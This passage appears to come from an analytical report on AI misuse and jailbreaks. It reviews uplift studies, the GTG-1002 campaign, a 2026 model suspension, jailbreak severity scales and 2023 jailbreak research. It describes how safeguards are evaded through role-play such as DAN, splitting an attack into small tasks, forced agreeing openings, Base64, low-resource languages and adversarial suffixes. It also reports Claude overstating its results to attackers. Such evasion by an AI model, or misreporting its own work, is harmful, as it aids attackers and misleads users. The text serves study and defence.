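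OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, with the experts given a version that did not refuse to answer. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI presented the result as a reason for more research, which was fair because a study of this size can easily miss a moderate effect.

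The gains in written plans grew as models improved. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. This weakens the claim that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine, but it doesn't show whether a better plan would work in a lab.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks. That share was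 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without.

Four of the 77 novices with language models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with the models to about six points better, so the models might have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The novices with models also did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with the models having no effect or reducing success.

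The trial is the best evidence the sceptics have. It shows that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a summer. But it tested novices rather than trained biologists with a gap in their knowledge, it ran for a fixed period, and its models are now more than a year old.

### GTG-1002 and the missing laboratory

The sceptics' argument about the hard parts of a crime is weaker for computer crime, because it doesn't require buying materials or keeping cells alive, and a model that can run programs can carry out many of the steps itself.

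In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002 and linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims it had identified.

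The operators jailbroke the model by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing problem, the model was given each piece of the work without the context that made it a crime.

In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (*Ars Technica*, 2025), Dan Goodin reported that outside researchers questioned how much of this was new. Some compared the AI to hacking tools, in use for years, that save time without changing what an attacker can do. The group had relied on common open-source software, and most of the intrusions had failed. One researcher, Dan Tentler, could not believe that attackers got such compliance from models that frustrated everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published none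 of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that defenders normally share so others can recognise an attack and check the account.

Anthropic had itself reported that Claude often overstated its results. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its findings. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret because it measures the share of actions regardless of their difficulty, and the operators may have made the hardest decisions themselves.

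If Anthropic's description is accurate, the marginal risk came mostly from saving labour. A capable group could attack more targets with fewer people, which raises N and barely changes p for any one target. A state intelligence service could have hired more people instead, but the saving would matter much more to a smaller gang that could not. Anthropic remains the only source for what happened inside the accounts, although others now treat the episode as settled. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber-security services, opens by presenting the episode as the moment when AI went from helping hackers to being the operator.

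### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute about marginal risk took a commercial model away from all its users for nearly three weeks.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so a jailbreak was a serious concern.

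Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they rephrased a security exercise as a request to repair code. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* noted that Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. A source suggested to Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

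On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which drew on unnamed sources on both sides. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 that evening.

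The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government had called at one o'clock, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both could be true if the earlier talks were less specific than the official implied. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of overconfidence and of dismissing the finding as isolated.

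In its first public statement, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen Fable 5 find were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. By this account, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because anyone could have got the same result from a model that nobody proposed to ban.

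Few outsiders had seen the report. One was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. She has experience judging such findings, but she got the report from Anthropic, the company it concerned. Techzine also thought the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The Executive Brief repeated this but noted that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

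The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) noted that Anthropic's position was awkward, because the company had spent months describing Mythos as exceptionally dangerous and now said that what leaked out of it was available anywhere. These claims are compatible, since a jailbreak can get harmless material from a dangerous model without reaching its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and said that Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests within that margin.

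The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what someone could have obtained by pushing the same technique further, which was closer to the government's concern. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. So the government was judging what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was judging the answers the researchers had obtained despite them. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but no independent test of that claim is public.

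Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Mishcon de Reya recounted two days after the export order that a federal judge had blocked that measure and found that it seemed designed to punish the company.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick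 as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". American law did not require such approval for a commercial chatbot when Fable 5 came out. One person familiar with the order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Putting a number on a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. In a follow-up post, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, developed with partners including Amazon, whose report had caused the trouble. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

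1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts.
2. Breadth is the number of distinct targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack once he knows it.
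4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise if they think it understates the danger but cannot lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, so the other three scores count only when a jailbreak adds marginal risk.

Anthropic illustrated the effect with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

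This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but a jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone repairing it, because other companies have released stronger models or attackers have better tools. The scale has the same weakness as the open-release argument, since it measures what one jailbreak adds to the current level of danger, not whether that level is acceptable. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's technique would presumably have scored CJS-0. That score would suit the company proposing the scale, though sceptics with no product to defend had been making the same comparison since 2023.

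Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared the draft with CVSS, a system that rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Organisations long used CVSS scores to decide what to repair, although the scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. A jailbreak scale could repeat the mistake, because a technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. The newsletter also warned that a scale owned by the companies being rated would lack credibility, and suggested that OWASP host it. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of a competing OWASP scoring project.

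Ownership matters in practice because outside researchers already argue with developers about severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, which Gleave wrote with others, describes laboratories that listen to reports but dispute how serious they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this is the experience of a tester the laboratories know well.

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic is a founding member. It gives four scores from zero to three, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each:

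| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Comparable to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must steer it | A novice can use it to start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

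The first two scores make up the severity of a jailbreak and the last two its likelihood. The Forum combines them into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain limiting how far the others can move the result. The baseline for capability gain shifts as models improve, as in Anthropic's draft. Attackers can already rent services that knock a website offline, so a model that only matches those services adds nothing, but one that outperforms them would score higher. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero on this score can still be harmful and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

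The framework covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum advised against relying on it before the comment period ends on 21 December. It rates a technique, not the damage done to a particular company. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft, another founding member, says the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences, such as whether someone gained access to data or set off an automated action. A company that has just suffered a jailbreak will need an assessment of those consequences more than a rating of the technique.

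### What a broken safeguard could now release

A rating that depends on other tools will rise when one model becomes more capable than they are. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published evidence of such a gap on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, told them to gain control of the research department's Windows systems, and gave them no human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

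Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Anthropic could reply that weaker models did the same work as Fable 5. That reply would fail for a jailbreak that unlocked all of this, at least in a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol. Few jailbreaks unlock everything, and AISI's result does not apply to the models with their safeguards on. But the result shows how much now depends on those safeguards. It was hard to say the same of a chatbot that gave vague answers about weapons in 2023.

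AISI's network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's. No human defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. A sceptic would also want to know how much the models could help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

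## Why safety training gives way to some prompts

Developers usually treated a jailbreak as a fault to repair. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2023 that exposing GPT-4 to the adversarial pressures of the real world had been "a great practice run for practical AI alignment", and Anthropic announced a version of Claude that it called less susceptible to adversarial attacks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) cited both statements in *Jailbroken* but argued that jailbreaks result from the way companies train chatbots, so repairing one does not remove the cause of others. What ordinary users had been doing since ChatGPT's first weeks offered support for both views.

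### Do Anything Now

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now". The user asks ChatGPT to play a character called DAN and states repeatedly that OpenAI's rules do not apply to him. In some versions, the character loses points whenever he refuses a request. The prompt gives the user no special access, but a language model has learned from many stories and scripts, so it can write lines for almost any character, including one who says things ChatGPT would normally refuse to say.

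In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how such prompts spread. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

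Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, first targeting GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard. Jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts, although the longer ones did not reliably work better. Many closely resembled harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game, which makes it hard for software to detect them by meaning.

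Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine members. The original DAN and its close variants spread most widely. The earliest copy in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums a month later, and the family stopped spreading after October. Later families added other tricks to the role-play, such as a claim that the user had special permission.

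To measure how often the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policies prohibited, from malware to legal advice. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question and failed if the model refused or gave a general description of the subject.

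With a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered prohibited questions 68.5% of the time on average. They already answered 41% and 44% without one, because they barely resisted some of the prohibited uses. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of direct questions about political lobbying, for example. The questions about illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of these when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both models, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

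OpenAI did eventually deal with most of these prompts. Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, GPT-3.5 was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add one and one when an old jailbreak contained the request. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise the jailbreaks without changing how it handled the questions. Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and three little-known prompts from outside the large families of jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time. OpenAI could therefore block a well-known prompt,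 though it took most of a year, and people who kept their own prompts private were largely unaffected.

### The same prompts on Bard and Bing Chat

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether jailbreaks written for ChatGPT worked on its competitors. They gathered 85 existing prompts, changed the product names where necessary, and combined each with 20 questions in four categories that all the companies prohibited. They ran each combination ten times on each of four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries. The prompts succeeded 21.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.1% on GPT-4, but only 0.4% on Bard and 0.6% on Bing Chat.

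Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, so the model alone can hardly explain a rate eleven times lower. Deng and colleagues concluded that Microsoft and Google had added filters outside the model. Another likely reason is that hobbyists had spent months refining these prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT, and few had done so on Bard. A prompt that works on one chatbot may well fail on another, even one built on a closely related model.

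The 21.1% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 is also far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on the same family of models. Deng and colleagues used only questions that every company prohibited. Shen and colleagues included subjects on which GPT-3.5 answered freely, and they used the families of prompts that had spread furthest. A general success rate for jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on which jailbreaks and questions the researchers chose.

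### Competing objectives

These studies show that jailbreaks worked but not why. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, the first of which they called *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak makes refusal conflict with the first two objectives.

In one such attack, the user asks the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, such as "of course, here you are". The instruction is harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then very unlikely to come next, because people who begin by agreeing seldom go on to decline. In another attack, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

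Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the formula that developers use in training. OpenAI had published the one for InstructGPT, an earlier model. In simplified form, the model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − k · log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward that human ratings predict, p₀ is the model before this stage of training and p is the model afterwards. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and k sets its weight. Without it, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. A model that fits this formula perfectly would have

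p(answer) / p(refusal) = [p₀(answer) / p₀(refusal)] · exp[(r_answer − r_refusal) / k].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for refusing a harmful request multiplies the odds of a refusal by 10,000. If the earlier model was ten times as likely to answer a plainly worded request as to refuse it, the trained model will be 1,000 times as likely to refuse as to answer. But if a jailbreak makes the earlier model a million times as likely to answer as to refuse, the trained model will still be 100 times as likely to answer. The developer could increase the reward for refusing, but the model would probably then refuse more harmless requests too.

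Real training does not reach this ideal, and the reward for refusing varies with the wording of the prompt. Still, the formula shows why the same training can be enough for one phrasing of a request and too weak for another.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. The companies had used such examples in their safety work, so the models should have been well prepared for them. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an answer on the subject, even an inaccurate one. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none.

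The most convincing results come from pairs of prompts that differed mainly in the part being tested. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when it had to begin with a phrase of agreement, but only 6% when it had to begin with a greeting. Rules that excluded the wording of a refusal worked 25% of the time, while the same rules reversed to encourage an apology never worked. Since the prompts in each pair were otherwise similar, it is unlikely that GPT-4 was merely confused by long or strange input.

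Combinations of simple attacks did much better. The strongest worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4, and the best result on Claude was 84%. For each request, every model answered at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues counted. They then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

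Claude's results also show how much training against one kind of attack can help. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues wrote that every role-play attack on it failed, although their table lists a 9% success rate for one of them. On GPT-4, most of the popular role-play prompts worked at least half the time. But Claude also refused a harmless question placed inside a role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

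### Abilities that safety training did not reach

Wei and colleagues called the second cause *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the first stage of training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

The clearest example was Base64, which programmers use to turn files into letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, and Claude answered 38%. GPT-4's less capable predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, lacked this weakness because it mostly could not understand the encoded requests.

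Wei and colleagues concluded from this that making models larger would not alone solve the problem and might make it worse, because safety training must cover every new ability. They also concluded that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects. A simple safety classifier will not detect a harmful request written in an encoding it cannot decode.

Human languages provide a larger test of the same idea. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests from English into 12 other languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4 engaged with the request. This happened for fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but for 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, which have relatively little text available for training. An attacker who tried four such languages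 and needed only one to work would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. For four languages with a great deal of text, including Italian and Mandarin, the figure was 11%.

This fits the second cause well. The Zulu requests contained no role-play, demand for an agreeing tone or other trick, so they created no obvious conflict between objectives. OpenAI had also done most of its safety work in English. But GPT-4 was less capable in Zulu as well as less safe. It answered 30% of the Zulu requests with nonsense or something beside the point, and its harmful replies tended to be less detailed than those from a popular English jailbreak.

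Yong and colleagues also tried four of the attacks that Wei and colleagues had used, on a newer version of GPT-4 from June 2023:

| Attack | Earlier GPT-4, 32 requests | June 2023 GPT-4, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 56% |
| Rules that exclude the wording of a refusal | 25% | 12% |
| Opening phrase of agreement | 22% | 2.5% |
| Base64 | 34% | 0.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the requests and the people judging the replies were different, but the fall for Base64 is too large for those differences to explain. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against Base64. If so, a developer can repair this kind of weakness fairly quickly once it is reported. But nobody has a list of all the forms in which a large model can understand a request.

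Neither study had access to GPT-4's internals or training data, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. Yong and colleagues said that they had shown how the attack worked but not why. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to show that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination, and it claims experimental support for mismatched generalisation. This evidence is useful, but it does not cleanly separate the two causes, because a combined attack may also put more pressure on a model's conflicting objectives.

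### Jailbreaks found by computer search

Until the summer of 2023, people devised most successful jailbreaks of chatbots by hand, thinking of a story, trying it, and adjusting it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a short string of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Once it had begun that way, the model usually went on to answer, for the reason Wei and colleagues had given. The strings contained some recognisable words but read largely like gibberish, and a person would have been unlikely to think of them.

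The search needs access to a model's parameters, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open-weight models. A single string could work for many different requests, making it a universal jailbreak. They developed one string using 25 requests on a version of Meta's Llama 2, and it also worked on 84 of 100 other requests.

They then tried strings developed on open-weight models against commercial chatbots whose parameters they had never seen. They used 388 new requests and counted a success when the chatbot made a reasonable attempt to comply.

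| Model | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures for PaLM 2 somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Zou and colleagues gave the model eight chances to produce a harmful reply to each prompt.

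This transfer from one model to another weakened the protection companies got from keeping their parameters secret. It also weakened their monitoring of customers, because an attacker who develops a jailbreak on his own computer sends the company nothing suspicious until the jailbreak is ready. Automation also makes blocked jailbreaks easier to replace. Somebody had to invent a new DAN prompt each time OpenAI blocked one, but an attacker can simply run the program again when a company blocks one of these strings.

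Zou and colleagues also saw a precedent in image recognition. Researchers had known for about a decade that tiny changes to a photograph could make a program misidentify it. Companies almost never used the best defences, because they were slow, made the program less accurate on normal pictures, and protected only against narrow kinds of attack. If language models followed the same pattern, repairs after training might never be enough.

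Zou and colleagues themselves gave several reasons to doubt that the attack would be so harmful. The strings worked best on GPT-3.5, which may have been because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models they had used, was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so partly copied its behavior. Newer models did better. Claude 2 resisted almost every attack, although a filter in front of the model may have been partly responsible. Zou and colleagues had informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. They thought the immediate harm was small because handwritten jailbreaks were already easy to find, but they expected it to grow as companies let language models act on their own.

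### A theorem about long prompts

Some researchers went further and argued that no amount of safety training could ever be enough. Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove it. They treated a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good.

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part. Safety training makes α very small, but Wolf and colleagues assume that it never reaches zero. When the model reads a prompt, the text itself is evidence about which writer is at work. If each sentence of the prompt is λ times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one, then after n sentences the odds that the model continues as the bad writer are

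[α / (1 − α)] · λⁿ.

Suppose α is one in a million and λ is ten. Six sentences bring the odds to about even, and eight bring them to 100 to one. If the developer then improves the training a thousandfold, so that α is one in a billion, the attacker needs only three more sentences. The necessary length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so even a huge improvement in training adds only a few sentences to the prompt.

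The first assumption, that α stays above zero, is plausible for current models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reproduce thousands of passages it had memorised in training, which suggests that later training had hidden this material without removing it.

The assumption that λ stays above one is more doubtful. Safety training includes conversations in which the user writes something vile and the chatbot politely refuses. If a model is trained on enough of these, a vile message from the user is no longer evidence of the bad writer, so λ falls towards one and the attacker's extra sentences achieve little.

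The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anybody can find it, that it will fit within the length the chatbot accepts, or that it will get past a separate classifier. It is therefore weaker than it first appears as a proof that every chatbot must remain open to jailbreaks, but it explains well why making bad behaviour rare is different from making it impossible.

### Learning from the prompt

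In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023), a philosopher at Macquarie University, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He starts from what makes language models useful, which is their ability to pick up a task from the prompt with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model shown a few English sentences with their French translations will translate the next sentence in the same manner.

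Some mathematical work suggests that in-context learning resembles a temporary round of training while the model processes a prompt. If so, a hostile prompt could temporarily undo safety training, as actual retraining does permanently. Millière cites one study in which 100 harmful examples were enough to retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and another in which a few harmful examples in the prompt got a model to answer new ones. He expected the problem to grow as models accepted longer prompts. In 2023, GPT-4 could take up to 32,000 tokens and Claude 2 up to 100,000.

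The second part of his argument resembles what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Developers want chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. In one 2023 jailbreak, the user posed as a grieving grandchild and asked the chatbot to play their late grandmother, who used to talk about her dangerous work at bedtime. Kindness and helpfulness both favour playing along, and only harmlessness favours refusing. The sentimental story also makes the request look unlike the harmful ones in the training examples.

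Millière concluded that companies could not fully remove the weakness without badly damaging the abilities people want. This persuasively explains why the problem is hard. A model that could not take on a new role or follow an unfamiliar instruction would resist many jailbreaks, but few people would pay for it.

The argument is less persuasive as a claim that the problem cannot be solved. Millière acknowledged that most of the mathematical work concerns very small models and may not apply to real ones. Even if jailbreaks and useful learning depend on the same mechanism, a developer may be able to train a model to use it selectively. People also learn from what others tell them, yet most can recognise some instructions they should not follow.

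### A hundred tries

An attacker can succeed by trying many times, and Millière compared jailbreaking with guessing passwords. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 299 tries it passes 95%. If a developer cuts the chance per try to 0.1%, the chance over 100 tries falls to about 10%, but an attacker can use a program to make 1,000 tries, which raises it back to about 63%.

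The results in different languages give a rough check on whether attempts succeed independently in practice. Yong and colleagues measured success rates of 53%, 43%, 29% and 16% in their four languages with the least text. If these successes were independent, at least one of the four languages should have worked for 84% of the requests. The actual figure was 79%, which is close but slightly lower, evidently because some requests were harder than others in every language.

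Someone who sends the same prompt again and again would take much longer to get past safety training than someone who varies it. A model that always chooses the most probable next word will give the same reply every time, so the hundredth try adds nothing to the first. The danger comes from trying many different prompts, as hobbyists on forums and automatic searches do.

A developer who cannot make each attempt less likely to succeed can still limit the number of attempts. If a company suspended an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding before the suspension, provided the company noticed the requests and the attacker could not open another account.

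## Whether defences hold, and what they cost ordinary users

A company that suspends suspicious accounts limits how often an attacker can try. In 2023 researchers and developers also worked on defences to make each attempt fail. These mostly did well against the attacks they were built for, but an attacker who knows about a defence can change tactics. Defences also hinder ordinary users.

### The defences of 2023

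The simplest defence is to train a model to refuse known jailbreaks, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 with jailbreaks written by contractors. The model learns to refuse prompts similar to its training examples, so attackers look for different ones. For example, after OpenAI had begun to block a popular jailbreak in GPT-3.5, light rewording made it largely effective again.

In image recognition, many researchers regard training on attacks as the strongest defence. A program can make a new attack on a training image in one to five steps, so developers can generate fresh attacks throughout training. This is much harder with language models. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that the automatic search by Zou and colleagues takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image program.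 They tried variants of this training on language models and concluded that the problem was still open.

They had more success with a filter for improbable text. The strings that Zou and colleagues' program produces read like gibberish, and a language model gives gibberish a low probability. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter calculates the average surprise

S = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1})

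and blocks the prompt if S exceeds a threshold. A long, ordinary prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 180 ordinary tokens average 3 and 20 tokens of gibberish average 9. The whole prompt then averages only 3.6. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time.

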